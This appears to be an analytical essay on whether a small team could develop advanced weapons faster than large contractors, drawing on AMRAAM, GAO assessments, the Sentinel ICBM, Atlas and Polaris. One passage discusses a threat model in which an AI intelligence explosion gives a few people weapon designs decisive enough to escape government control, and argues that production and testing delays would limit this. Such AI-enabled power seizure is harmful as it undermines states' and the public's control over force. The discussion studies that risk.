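# Can a Single Small Team Outpace Large Defence Contractors in Developing Advanced Weapons?

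## What the question asks, and the stages a weapon goes through

Governments buy most of their advanced weapons, such as combat aircraft, warships and guided missiles, from large companies, and the work usually takes many years. Design alone can go much faster. In the 1960s, three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible design for a nuclear bomb in about two and a half years. A large US weapon programme takes just over 12 years on average to deliver, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. But the physicists stopped at a design on paper, while the 12 years run until troops can use the weapon. Whether a small team can outpace a large contractor therefore depends on which part of the work is compared, what makes the team small, and what counts as finishing.

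### Six stages in the life of a missile

The Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM) is a radar-guided missile that fighter aircraft carry. It has been in service with the US Air Force since 1991. Its development was troubled and left a long public record. In *The Development of the Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile*, a case study for the research institute RAND, Mayer (1993) described years of delay and repeated attempts in Congress to cut or stop the programme, though he judged that the missile would do what the Air Force wanted.

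A weapon starts as an idea, which in a state programme is written down as a requirement. With the older Sparrow missile, a pilot had to keep flying towards the target and keep the aircraft's radar on it. For what became AMRAAM, the US Air Force wanted a missile that would find the target on its own after launch and was light enough for the wingtips of the small F-16 fighter. The Air Force and the Navy approved that requirement in August and September 1976. This stage needs experienced people and some simulation, but few industrial facilities. It can still be slow. Congress withheld the money for fiscal year 1978, which delayed the programme by about six months, and the programme passed its first formal milestone only in November 1978, according to the dates in the US Department of Defense's *AIM-120 Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)* (2014).

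Design comes next, and it too mainly requires skilled people. Five companies studied how to meet the requirement and proposed very different missiles. Turning a concept into detailed drawings and software is a larger job. AMRAAM's engineers had to fit a complete radar into a narrow tube, and several of the people Mayer interviewed described the difficulty of "getting the missile inside the missile". Design also continues during the later stages. In 1985, seven years after the first milestone, the Air Force started a major redesign to make the missile cheaper to build.

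A prototype is a working example that a team builds to test a design before production. Building one takes workshops, test equipment and suppliers willing to deliver parts in ones and twos. The Air Force paid two companies, Hughes Aircraft and Raytheon, to build prototype missiles and fire ten each over 33 months. When it ended the firings on 2 December 1981, Raytheon had fired five and Hughes three. Hughes then won a contract, with a ceiling price of $526 million, for full-scale development, which means turning a prototype into something a factory can make. The contract included priced options for the first two production lots. A newcomer with a good prototype may have no such options, and people in the defence business call the gap between a successful prototype and a funded production contract the valley of death.

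Testing overlaps with all of these stages, but it is treated separately here because it relies on things the developer often does not own. Each live shot uses up a missile and needs a launch aircraft, a target and a cleared range. The formal tests of AMRAAM began in October 1983, and the Air Force finished its initial operational tests with production missiles in June 1990. "You're lucky to get one shot off a month," one manager told Mayer. A later version of the missile needed only seven live shots in its operational test, but these fell behind schedule, partly because of a software update and in large part because of problems at the range. The Department of Defense recorded that the target drones were away on deployment, that an unrelated accident grounded them, and that budget cuts sent staff home. Better engineers would not have shortened these delays at the range. Fox (2004), in *Test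 and evaluation trends and costs for aircraft guided weapons*, started from the observation that testing takes more time and money as weapons grow more complex.

Most of the money goes to production. At the end of 2013, the Department of Defense expected to spend about $3 billion on developing AMRAAM over its whole life and $17.5 billion on buying 16,427 missiles, which put procurement at some 86 per cent of the total. The money pays for tooling, factory space, trained workers, parts, and the slow work of reducing the cost of each missile. Under a 1986 cost plan, that cost was to fall from $3.1 million in 1987, including start-up costs, to $360,000 in 1990. As part of the same effort, the Air Force planned to spend $330 million on the 1985 redesign and save $1.3 billion in production. Spending is still on this scale, although the missile has been in service for 35 years. *Pentagon awards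 Raytheon up to $20.7 billion to nearly double AMRAAM production* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a September 2026 contract with a maximum value about equal to the 2013 estimate for the whole programme, though in dollars of a different year. Raytheon's parent company, RTX (2026), says the goal is to make at least 1,900 missiles a year at plants in Arizona, Alabama and Massachusetts.

Fielding means giving the weapon to trained units, with spares, support and tactics. The first milestone is initial capability, which GAO describes as the point where some units have received the system and can operate and maintain it. The Air Force reached that point with AMRAAM in September 1991 and the Navy two years later, but a joint repair depot didn't open until July 1999. Some of the missile's official requirements concern ground crews. For example, three people must be able to load four missiles from a trailer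 within 20 minutes, and in trials they took 18. This stage depends on pilots, mechanics, instructors and storerooms, nearly all of them the customer's, so a developer can do little on its own to speed it up.

### Who does the work, and how ready the technology is

The prime contractor signs the main contract with a government and is responsible for the whole weapon. A subcontractor supplies a part or a service to the prime contractor or to another supplier. Hughes was the prime contractor for AMRAAM's development, and the Air Force soon brought in Raytheon as a second producer. By 2014 Raytheon was delivering the missiles with rocket motors from Nordic Ammunition Group, a specialist firm. RTX now says the missile has "hundreds of small and mid-sized suppliers". If the company's own description is roughly right, a contest between small firms and a large contractor is partly between firms that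 already work together.

Systems integration is the task of making separately built parts work together as one weapon, and making that weapon work with the aircraft that carry it. AMRAAM had to work with seven types of aircraft from three countries, each with its own radar and connections. In 1989 the Air Force found that when F-15 fighter pilots throttled back, air spilling from the engine intakes shook the missiles hard enough to crack their fins. According to an official whom Mayer quoted, the people who looked after the Sparrow missile had met the same problem, but nobody had passed it on. The repair was manageable, but the fault came from how two organisations' products interacted, and neither organisation would have found it by improving its own product.

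Engineers and auditors rate the maturity of a single technology using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9. The table summarizes the definitions that GAO applies to US weapons.

| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principle |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, with little or no proof |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work support the idea, element by element |
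| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work together in a realistic simulated setting |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a close imitation of real conditions |
| 7 | A prototype at or near the final system works in real conditions, for example in an aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system works on actual missions |

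GAO counts a technology as mature enough for product development at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites, which are hard to test in space beforehand. AMRAAM shows the risk of starting with less mature technology. Its planners relied on a new kind of radar transmitter that Hughes had demonstrated as a laboratory assembly, which would be about level 4 on this scale. They expected its power output to improve in time, but it did not, so Hughes went back to an older kind of transmitter and then struggled to fit everything into the missile. Programmes still start with immature technologies, as did 18 of 40 US programmes that entered a fast-track procurement route between 2018 and 2025. The F-15EX fighter entered the same route with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years, though it had an easy start because it is a new version of a 1970s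 aircraft.

A small team that starts with technologies at level 7 may look very quick because someone else has already paid to develop them through the first six levels. The scale also doesn't measure cost or quantity, so a technology can be at level 9 even if only a handful of copies exist.

### What "small" and "outpace" can mean

By headcount, a small team is one group of up to a few hundred people under one leader. But headcount alone is a poor measure of a team's resources. The three bomb designers, for example, worked for a national laboratory.

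A team can also be small in resources, with little money, no plant of its own and no claim on anyone else's. This is much harder to overcome. Hughes had to put $255 million of its own money into AMRAAM when development overran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Rolls Out Advanced Missile*. The same overrun would have put a company without reserves or a patient backer out of business, however good its engineers were.

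A small group can also control large resources. A government programme office or the head of a big laboratory can direct billions of dollars' worth of work done by many other people. Such a group may decide quickly and may be able to skip some of the committees that slowed AMRAAM, but it still has to wait for the factories and test ranges that carry out its decisions. This is perhaps the most important case for questions about power, because a few people could end up commanding a great deal of force without having built any of it.

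"Outpace" also needs defining, since a team can be first to a design, a working prototype, or a useful quantity in service. In the AMRAAM missile programme, these stages were years apart. Five companies had designs on paper by about the time of the first milestone in November 1978. Hughes and Raytheon had fired prototypes within about three years of that date, the first production missiles arrived after nearly ten, and the Air Force had its initial capability after nearly thirteen. Comparing a newcomer's prototype with a contractor's fielded weapon could therefore make the newcomer look much faster even if both worked at the same pace. The time taken also depends on the starting date. AMRAAM reached initial capability fifteen years after the 1976 requirement, but just under ten years after Hughes's development contract.

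A lead at one of these points does not necessarily carry over to another. Raytheon had fired more prototypes than Hughes when the test firings ended in December 1981, but it lost the development contract five days later. Hughes rolled out the first production missile, though Raytheon holds the 2026 production contract. Neither company was a small team, which if anything strengthens the example, because Raytheon had the money and plant to follow up its lead and still was not the first to roll out a production missile.

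A decisive lead is a lead in weapons large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, including a state. People who study the risks of AI ask about it because of a hypothesised intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability rises rapidly. This might give one company or a few people weapon designs far ahead of everyone else's. If a design were enough to secure a decisive lead, such a group could escape any government's control. But if testing, production and fielding still took years, its rivals would have time to notice and respond.

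## Where the time and money go in a large weapon programme

How much time a small team could save depends on what takes up the years between a requirement and a weapon in service. GAO's 24 annual assessments of the most expensive US programmes are probably the best public record of those years. The July 2026 assessment covers 104 programmes, on which the Department of Defense plans to spend over $2.4 trillion. That total excludes classified programmes and the cost of keeping the weapons in service. Of the 104 programmes, 75 are major programmes on the ordinary route, 23 are on a fast-track route meant to take no more than five years, and six are future programmes not yet on any route.

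Forty-six of the 72 major programmes with cost data have become more expensive, by a total of $122 billion, while 16 have become cheaper, by a total of $47 billion. Higher prices explain only part of the growth. Among the programmes that GAO studied closely, the two largest increases came from a plan to buy more aircraft carriers and the rising cost of a new class of ballistic missile submarine.

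### How GAO measures the 12 years

GAO counts the months from a programme's start to its initial capability, including any time on the fast-track route before it moved to the ordinary one. Of the 75 major programmes, 43 have reached initial capability, taking an average of 11 years (132 months). Another 17 are expected to average about 12.4 years (149 months). The other 15 have no date or a classified one.

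The headline figure of "over 12 years" appears to describe the 17 programmes still under way. The average for all 60 programmes with dates is about 11.4 years. The headline figure is therefore largely a forecast based on the programmes' own dates.

GAO expects the average to rise because it doubts some of those dates. The average also leaves out six programmes that have not yet set a new date for initial capability, most of them after long delays. Other programmes have postponed earlier steps without changing the final date. In its 2025 assessment, GAO found that six programmes had delayed initial capability by more than a year. In 2026 it found only two, but eight more had delayed the tests or production decisions that have to come first. The new ballistic missile submarine is officially six months late, although its programme office estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind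 its contract date. The average also changes from year to year as programmes join and leave the list, so a rise would not by itself prove that the work had slowed.

The date of a declared milestone can be misleading, because the contractor may not have delivered all the required equipment by then. The Air Force declared an initial capability for its KC-46A refuelling aircraft in October 2024. At the time of the 2026 assessment, Boeing had not delivered the full set of 18 aircraft, nine sets of refuelling pods and two spare engines that the programme requires.

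### How the delays build up

Many delays begin with technology that is not ready. Some of the 18 fast-track programmes that started with immature technologies relied on ones at readiness level 3 or 4. GAO has found that moving up a single level can take several years and gets harder near the top of the scale, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. A programme that starts at level 4 with five years to finish could therefore use up most of its time before it begins to assemble the weapon.

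It can also be unclear how ready a technology is. The Army's XM30 fighting vehicle entered the fast-track route in 2018, but the programme took seven years to identify the technologies it depended on, and several turned out to be immature. On a new short-range air defence missile, the programme office judged some technologies less mature than the two competing contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials couldn't fully explain the difference, but thought the companies might have applied the readiness scale less strictly.

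Once hardware exists, engineers test it, find what fails, change the design and test again. The crew of a KC-46A tanker steers the refuelling boom using remote cameras, and the original cameras gave such poor depth perception that an operator could scratch a stealth aircraft with the boom. The redesign has slipped by another year. Engineers also found cracked drain lines on the tanker in 2020, and Boeing had a design for the repair by September 2025. Meanwhile the Air Force has kept buying aircraft that it will have to refit later. By January 2026 it had ordered 173 and received 101. The programme office says this is the fastest and cheapest way to full capability. That may be true for a tanker the Air Force needs now, but each aircraft built before the redesign is ready adds to the repair work.

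Each round of testing also depends on equipment being available. The Air Force flew six tests of its new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, in 2025. It must more than double that pace to fly the remaining 27 before operational testing starts in September 2027. The missile's initial capability slipped by four months, largely because the old aircraft that support the tests were often out of order.

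Proving that a weapon is reliable takes many trials. If a missile works on a fraction *r* of its flights, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *r*ⁿ. For a missile that works 63 per cent of the time, the chance of five successes in a row is about one in ten. Five straight successes therefore show, with 90 per cent confidence, only that the missile works at least 63 per cent of the time. Showing at least 90 per cent reliability with the same confidence takes 22 successes in a row, and showing at least 99 per cent takes 230. Programmes can make fewer flights because ground tests and simulation supply some of the evidence, but a talented team needs as many trials as a mediocre one.

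The Air Force has cut the planned test flights of its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile from seven to five, and officials told GAO that there was "effectively zero margin left in the schedule". One serious failure would probably prevent the programme from finishing all five flights within its five years. The Air Force also plans to buy more operational missiles before the flights have demonstrated all of the expected performance. If a late flight then exposes a fault, it will have to repair missiles it has already paid for.

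Safety approval is a separate task. By October 2025 the Air Force had approved seven of about 80 certification plans for the new presidential aircraft, a modified airliner. Nuclear weapons face stricter checks, and a late software change could delay nuclear certification of the Long Range Standoff missile.

A factory then has to make the weapon the same way every time. The Army will field its second battery of Dark Eagle hypersonic missiles at least six months late because the work standards for production were missing, inconsistent or unclear. GE Aerospace, which is developing a new engine for Army helicopters, and its suppliers have struggled to set up manufacturing and quality processes at the original cost. Experienced people left, and the company had to rework hardware and paperwork. Large warships are also delayed. The first 13 follow-on ships of the latest Arleigh Burke destroyer type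 are 55 months behind schedule, which GAO attributed to hiring problems, supply chains and frequent design changes.

Changing requirements after design work has started can cause delay, because engineers have to repeat some of the work. GE's engine was also meant for a new scout helicopter, but the Army stopped developing that helicopter in 2024 and has since delayed the start of the engine's production by about three years. Delay can also come from keeping requirements fixed for too long, since engineers may build something that nobody wants. The Army has spent eight years and three attempts on an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Army produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage.

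Finally, Congress approves the money one year at a time. The government's budget request for fiscal year 2026 contained nothing for the helicopter engine, and work would have stopped that year if Congress hadn't added $175 million. Air Force leaders stretched production of the Long Range Standoff missile by a year to ease a short-term budget squeeze, and total costs rose by $347 million.

### Why software takes so much testing

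Fighter aircraft now contain far more software than they once did. Published counts give about 1,000 lines of code for the F-4, which first flew in 1958, and about 1.7 million for the F-22, which entered service in 2005. The newer F-35 has about 5.6 million. These counts vary with what they include. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli treat such growing complexity as one reason rivals find advanced weapons hard to copy.

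If programmers leave 5.9 defects in every 1,000 lines, the F-4 would have about six defects, the F-22 about 10,000 and the F-35 about 33,000 (5,600 × 5.9 = 33,040). The rate is assumed, not measured from the F-35's code. Careful programmers leave fewer defects, and the number also depends on whether they are counted before or after the first tests. Many defects would be trivial, but the team can't know which ones until it has examined them.

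Before an engineer can fix a defect, a tester has to reproduce it, which may be possible on a laboratory copy of the aircraft's computers or only in flight. The engineer then finds the fault in the code and corrects it. The team also repeats tests that the software had already passed, because a change in one place can break something elsewhere. If this took two working days per defect, 33,000 defects would take 66,000 days, or 300 years of work for one engineer at 220 days a year. A team of 100 would need three years for the repairs, in addition to the time needed to write the software and fly the aircraft.

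The Department of Defense also requires every programme to test its defences against cyberattack. The department's guidebook sets out six phases, from a study of the requirements to a mock attack on a trained unit using the system.

Software problems already delay several programmes. Slow software work, missing spare parts and a shortage of maintenance staff have delayed the T-7, a new training jet. The Air Force decided to start production in April 2026, although most development tests will continue until April 2028. On a new missile-warning satellite, the cost of the sensor payload rose by about $340 million, partly because its software was so complex.

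A small team could write much less code by building a simpler weapon. If it wanted to match every function of the F-35, it would face a similar number of defects with fewer people to find them. Automated tools may change how many people this takes, but someone still has to show that the finished software works in the aircraft.

### The Sentinel missile, 2016 to 2026

Most of these causes appear in the Sentinel programme, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. The programme started in September 2016. Four years later the Department of Defense approved full development, a decision known as Milestone B, and the Air Force awarded a $13.3 billion development contract, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base. Northrop Grumman became the prime contractor.

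In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost of its Sentinel missile programme had exceeded a legal limit. Under the Nunn-McCurdy statute, the government must end a programme whose unit cost rises 25 per cent or more above its baseline, unless a senior official certifies that it should continue. William LaPlante, the official in charge, certified Sentinel in July 2024. The Department of Defense then estimated the cost at $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate, which implies an original estimate of about $78 billion. LaPlante also withdrew the programme's Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure it.

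The new estimate already assumed savings. *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* (Liang, 2024) reported that the cost would have reached $160 billion without changes to the plan. These sums are in 2020 dollars and exclude the nuclear warhead, which was expected to cost another $15.9 billion. In June 2025, GAO put the cost at more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion, or about 37 per cent, above the initial estimate. The two calculations probably use different price years and versions of the estimate, so it would be wrong to treat the lower number as a saving.

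Most of the growth came from work on the ground. The Minuteman III system has more than 600 facilities in five states, including 450 silos, and GAO notes that it has operated for over 50 years, although it was intended to last ten. Officials told reporters in 2024 that they had approved development without a mature understanding of the ground work. The Air Force has since decided to build new silos, partly because Sentinel is larger than the old missile. That decision and the wider restructuring require another environmental impact statement, according to Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month*. The size of the launch control centres was also undecided for years. In September 2026, General Dale White, who now oversees the programme, said he had to bring the senior commanders together to settle it, and that most of the centres' design was now fixed.

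The missile itself is further along but unfinished. By January 2026 the programme had cut its list of critical technologies from 18 to 15, and only four of those were mature. Several parts had shown problems in ground tests. The programme had written about 18 per cent of its software, and that share had hardly changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to settle the requirements first. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) also reports that neither the Air Force nor the contractor had finalized the software design.

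In September 2026 the Air Force stacked a complete but inert Sentinel missile on a test pad in California. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026) reports the official view that the exercise put all the subsystems on track for flights in 2027. The exercise showed that the parts fit and crews can handle them, but the missile has not yet flown. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* puts the first launch from the pad in June 2027.

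| Event | Earlier plan | Latest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for full development | Given in September 2020, withdrawn in July 2024 | December 2026 |
| First launch from a test pad | Not in the previous test plan | June 2027 |
| First launch from a silo | March 2028 | April to June 2030 |
| Initial deployment | May 2029 | Early 2030s |
| Cost in 2020 dollars | About $78 billion | $140.9 billion, with a new estimate due by the end of 2026 |

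The first-flight dates are hard to compare because the test plan has changed. GAO's previous assessment gave March 2028 for the first flight, which was then to be a launch from a silo. The first flight is now a launch from a pad, planned for about nine months earlier, but the silo launch has been delayed by about two years. Comparing only the first-flight dates would wrongly suggest that the programme has caught up. Launching from a pad first may still be sensible, since engineers will learn how the missile flies before the silo is ready.

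Sentinel still has no reliable total cost, and GAO says the estimates from the 2024 review will remain uncertain until the new Milestone B decision. In February 2026, programme officials dismissed GAO's concerns as out of date, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026). In September, White said that the programme was on track for the decision and that the cost was "within the realm of what we have talked about all along", but also that his staff were not "anywhere near a number right now". The U.S. Air Force still aims for an initial capability in the early 2030s, at least 14 years after the programme started. The old missiles may have to serve until 2050.

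### Which delays a small team could avoid

No team can avoid the time it takes to mature a new technology, repeat a failed test, or collect enough successful trials to trust a weapon. Every team must also find the defects in its software and get a factory to produce the same item every time. These tasks come from physics and the need for proof. But a small team can choose an easier task by using parts that already work, writing less code, and building something cheap enough to test often. Sentinel leaves almost no room for that choice, because the Air Force wants a nuclear missile on constant alert in hundreds of silos.

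Rules and incentives also cause delay. A team with its own money does not have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. If it sets its own requirement, it can drop a feature that turns out to be too hard, whereas a military programme may need several commands to agree. It can also stop early. GAO argues that government programmes rarely do, because officials must secure money years ahead, before they understand the work, and then spend it quickly or risk losing it to another programme. GAO calls the result "fail slow". The Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before cancelling it in April 2026. The Navy took up contract options worth over $3.4 billion for six frigates of a new class before the basic design was complete, and has since stopped work on four of them.

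GAO argues that much of this delay is avoidable, and points to successful companies that make complex products combining hardware and software. These companies review the case for each product at least every six months and drop technologies that are not ready. They hold back the largest sums until they have a proven design for a first version that customers can use, and add further functions later. Only 16 of the 48 weapon programmes that GAO asked were developing such a first version in full or planned to. However, GAO chose 14 companies known for innovation and financial success, so its sample would leave out any that used the same methods and failed.

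Some weapons are also poorly suited to this approach. Sentinel officials considered a minimal first version but rejected it, citing the missile's role in nuclear deterrence. They prefer to deliver the capability in stages, and are also testing construction methods and building a full-scale prototype silo. The Long Range Standoff programme plans to deliver everything at once. A company can release a basic product and use customers' complaints to improve it, but the Air Force has no similar way to learn from a nuclear missile in use.

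The fast-track route spares programmes many of the steps that apply to major ones, but GAO sees growing evidence that it does not deliver usable weapons faster. The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber started on this route and now expects to take 14 years from then to reach initial capability. The comparison is imperfect, since many fast-track programmes began with immature technology and would have been slow under any rules. But it suggests that paperwork is not the main obstacle, and that a team that avoids the procedures but keeps the same technical ambitions will save less time than it hopes.

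An order to go faster doesn't remove the technical work either. Army leaders have brought forward the planned dates for a new assault aircraft, by at least three months for the first prototype and 18 months for the start of production. An earlier review had rated the previous schedule as high risk and found that production might start up to 18 months late. The aircraft is also growing heavier than planned, and officials told GAO that the earlier prototype date has limited their ability to reduce its weight in time.

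There is a good case for keeping outside checks, even slow ones. Without the Nunn-McCurdy review, the Air Force might have continued with Sentinel using a ground plan it had not understood. GAO, which does not usually defend slow procedures, describes the review as an opportunity to correct the programme's basic faults. Independent cost estimates are useful too. Analysts in the Secretary of Defense's office and the Air Force differed by $1.9 billion in their estimates of the Long Range Standoff missile's production cost, and programme officials now base their budget request on the higher figure. A government that relied only on a weapon's builders would learn of such gaps later, when it had fewer options.

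GAO proposes earlier scrutiny. In its 2026 assessment, it recommended that fast-track programmes start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. The Department of Defense agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Nearly all the related recommendations from three GAO reports between 2022 and 2024 also remain unimplemented. In November 2025 the department announced a broad reform of weapons buying, with more flexibility and a new process for setting requirements. GAO considers it too early to see results. If the reform works, large contractors will face fewer of the delays that now make small teams look fast.

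## How contractors and subcontractors divide and join the work

Even if reform removes much of the paperwork, someone still has to divide a weapon into pieces that separate companies can build, and then make the pieces work together. This is the main job of a prime contractor, which often builds only part of the weapon. Large contractors' methods today owe a good deal to two American missile programmes of the 1950s, the Air Force's Atlas and the Navy's Polaris. In each programme, one government office directed the work of many companies.

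### From one requirement to thousands of parts

Engineers start from a requirement for the whole weapon. For an American ballistic missile of the early 1960s, this might have been to carry a one-megaton warhead 5,000 miles and land it within a mile of the target. The engineers split this into requirements for payload, range and accuracy, then kept splitting those until they had thousands, each tied to a component or a procedure. Components that do one job together, such as the engines or the guidance, form a subsystem, and each subsystem can go to a different company.

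The engineers also have to divide the whole weapon's weight, electrical power, reliability and similar quantities among its subsystems. On the Air Force's missiles, they calculated that nine test flights in ten had to succeed for a missile to have an even chance of working in a war. They therefore allowed each subsystem to fail on only 2 to 3 per cent of flights. If a missile has four subsystems that all have to work, and each fails independently on 2.5 per cent of flights, the missile works on 0.975⁴, or about 90 per cent, of its flights. If one of the four fails on 10 per cent of flights instead, the missile works on only about 83 per cent.

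The next task is to write a specification for every boundary between subsystems. Each one covers where the bolts go, which signals cross, and how much heat and vibration each side must tolerate. A power engineer who wants to raise the supply from 5 volts to 7 cannot do so alone, because every part that draws the power would have to change too. On a well-run programme, a board drawn from all the affected groups decides on such changes, and each proposal includes an estimate of its cost and delay.

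The prime contractor then decides which subsystems to make and which to buy. The companies that sell to it directly are the first tier of suppliers. They buy from a second tier, which buys from a third, and so on down to firms that make screws or metal alloys. Each company normally deals only with the tier directly below it.

Integration runs in the opposite direction to the division of work, from small pieces to large ones. Engineers on the Air Force's missiles tested single components first and then assemblies. They fired the engines with the airframe held down on a stand, did the same with a complete missile, and only then flew one, as the programme's commander, Major General Bernard Schriever, explained in the Air University Quarterly Review (1957). Testing in this order can catch a bad valve on a workbench, where it costs little, before it destroys a whole missile in flight.

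### The arithmetic of coordination

Dividing the work also reduces the number of pairs of people who have to talk to each other. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which makes 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If a manager splits the 100 people into ten teams of ten that talk to each other only through their leaders, each team has 45 pairs and the ten leaders have another 45, for a total of 10 × 45 + 45 = 495. The table extends this to 1,000 people by grouping the team leaders in tens, with a leader for each group.

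| People | Pairs if anyone may talk to anyone | Pairs if teams of ten talk through leaders | Hand-offs between engineers in the most distant teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 5 |

The last column shows the effect of information lost in hand-offs. If each hand-off has a 95 per cent chance of passing on a technical point intact, which is an assumed figure, the point has only a 77 per cent chance of remaining intact after five. Written specifications exist largely so that engineers do not have to pass on such points in conversation.

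The same arithmetic lies behind Brooks's law. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training from the people who are already behind, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. A team that grows from 10 to 15 has 50 per cent more people but goes from 45 possible pairs to 105. Brooks called his law an oversimplification, and it doesn't apply to work that divides cleanly, such as digging a ditch. The formula also counts every possible pair, although most pairs of engineers on a large programme never need to speak.

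Dividing work into modules succeeds when the specification contains nearly everything that engineers on either side of a boundary need to tell each other. Weight often makes this difficult. On Atlas, a small change in the weight of the warhead and its nose cone greatly changed the size of the missile, so nobody could settle the airframe or the number of engines separately. New technology also causes trouble because the engineers don't yet know what belongs in the specification. Sometimes the knowledge exists but is left out of the specification, as with AMRAAM's cracked fins.

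In a team of ten, all 45 pairs of members can talk directly, and they can change how work is divided between them in an afternoon, without going through a change board. This probably explains part of the speed of small design groups such as Lockheed's Skunk Works. The advantage shrinks once the team has to buy parts from other companies, because it then needs specifications, as large contractors do.

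### Atlas: one office and many contractors

The aircraft company Convair began working on long-range missiles in 1946 and continued with its own money after the Air Force cancelled the project in 1948. In early 1954 a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann advised that the United States could have an intercontinental missile years sooner with more money and stronger central management. The Air Force gave the Atlas missile its highest priority that May. According to a history by the Space and Missile Systems Center, the successor to the office that ran the programme, that office opened in California on 1 July, and Schriever took command a month later.

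Schriever made Convair one of several "associate contractors", each with its own Air Force contract, instead of the prime contractor, as was usual. He thought Convair was keeping guidance and electronics for itself despite having little experience of either. The usual arrangement had worked for aircraft. Boeing had done the systems engineering for the B-52 bomber, and everything on the first one worked on delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964). For the missile, Schriever gave the systems engineering to a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, which Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had recently left Hughes Aircraft to found. It had no factory, and in February 1955 the Air Force barred it from making missile hardware so that it could judge the contractors' work without competing for it.

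Somebody had to make that kind of judgement because the choices involved more than one company. To hit a target harder, for instance, engineers could improve the guidance, enlarge the warhead or build a better engine, and each contractor favoured the option that suited its own business. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a congressional committee that studied the arrangement in 1961 called the systems engineer a "technical judge or arbitrator".

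Ramo-Wooldridge's small team soon produced a better design for Atlas than Convair, the established contractor. Convair maintained that the missile was ready for production engineering and that further studies would only delay it. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers, working with the Atomic Energy Commission, found that a blunter nose cone would cut the weight at the missile's tip from about 7,000 to 3,500 pounds. The whole missile could then weigh 240,000 pounds instead of 460,000 and fly with three engines instead of five. Ramo-Wooldridge received only $833,608 for its work on the programme in the year to June 1955, but it also had the Air Force's authority behind it and several years of Convair's work to start from.

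Building the Atlas missile took far more people. Air University Quarterly Review listed 17 major contractors for Atlas and its sister missiles, Titan and Thor, in 1957. Air Force officials usually chose a contractor within 90 days of writing a description of the job, and let it start under a short letter contract before agreeing the full terms. New plants and test sites for the three missiles cost nearly $500 million, of which the government paid about $400 million. The San Diego Reader, a local weekly, put the Atlas workforce at more than 100,000 people by the end of the decade, including subcontractors, but that figure is best treated as rough.

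Schriever gained most of his speed by cutting approvals and overlapping stages. In 1955 he showed his superiors that the programme needed 38 approvals or agreements from officials. The Secretary of Defense then let him submit one annual plan to special committees, and the average wait for a contract for industrial facilities fell from 251 days to 43 by 1958. Schriever also had companies build factories and bases, and had crews trained, while engineers were still designing the missile. This concurrency, as he called it, was expensive because a late design change could force contractors to scrap tooling and rebuild parts of a base.

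Informality also caused trouble. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often agreed changes with contractors in person and left no record, so by 1956 contractors were building things that their contracts did not describe and had run up unbudgeted costs. Agreeing on new procedures took more than six months. The contractors also worried that Ramo-Wooldridge would become a competitor, and some refused to send it their documents. The Air Force eventually turned to a non-profit company, the Aerospace Corporation, founded in 1960, to do the systems engineering for its space programmes.

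Atlas test flights began in 1957, and only three of the first eight succeeded. Strategic Air Command, which would have to use the missile, first launched one on 9 September 1959, a little over five years after Schriever's office opened. A year later its officers complained that they had so far had no chance of launching an Atlas and hitting a target. They preferred bombers and were asking for more, but Schriever's own staff also had doubts about the missiles. In April 1960 one of his deputies put their reliability at 56 per cent, while the Air Force was telling Congress that it was close to 80 per cent.

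Engineers traced several failures to missiles that no longer matched their drawings, because people had altered them on the launch pad without recording the changes. The Air Force office that had done most to escape procedure responded with change boards and strict records, a practice called configuration control that it took largely from Boeing. The next missile, Minuteman, arrived on time and at its planned cost. Some of the credit belongs to its solid fuel, which eliminated the pumps and leaking pipes that had caused trouble on Atlas.

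Five years is fast for a weapon of this size, but that figure excludes work done before 1954. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the engines and some other Atlas systems were nearly in final form before work on the three-engine version began, because the Air Force had paid for them under earlier programmes such as the Navaho missile.

### Polaris and its planning charts

Between 1955 and 1960, the Navy's Special Projects Office, under Rear Admiral William Raborn, developed and fielded a missile that could be fired from a submerged submarine, along with the submarines to carry it, according to Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*. The office had to track an estimated quarter of a million components, according to *How PERT Transformed Project Management* by Booz Allen, the consultancy that helped the Navy create the Program Evaluation and Review Technique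 (PERT) to plan the work.

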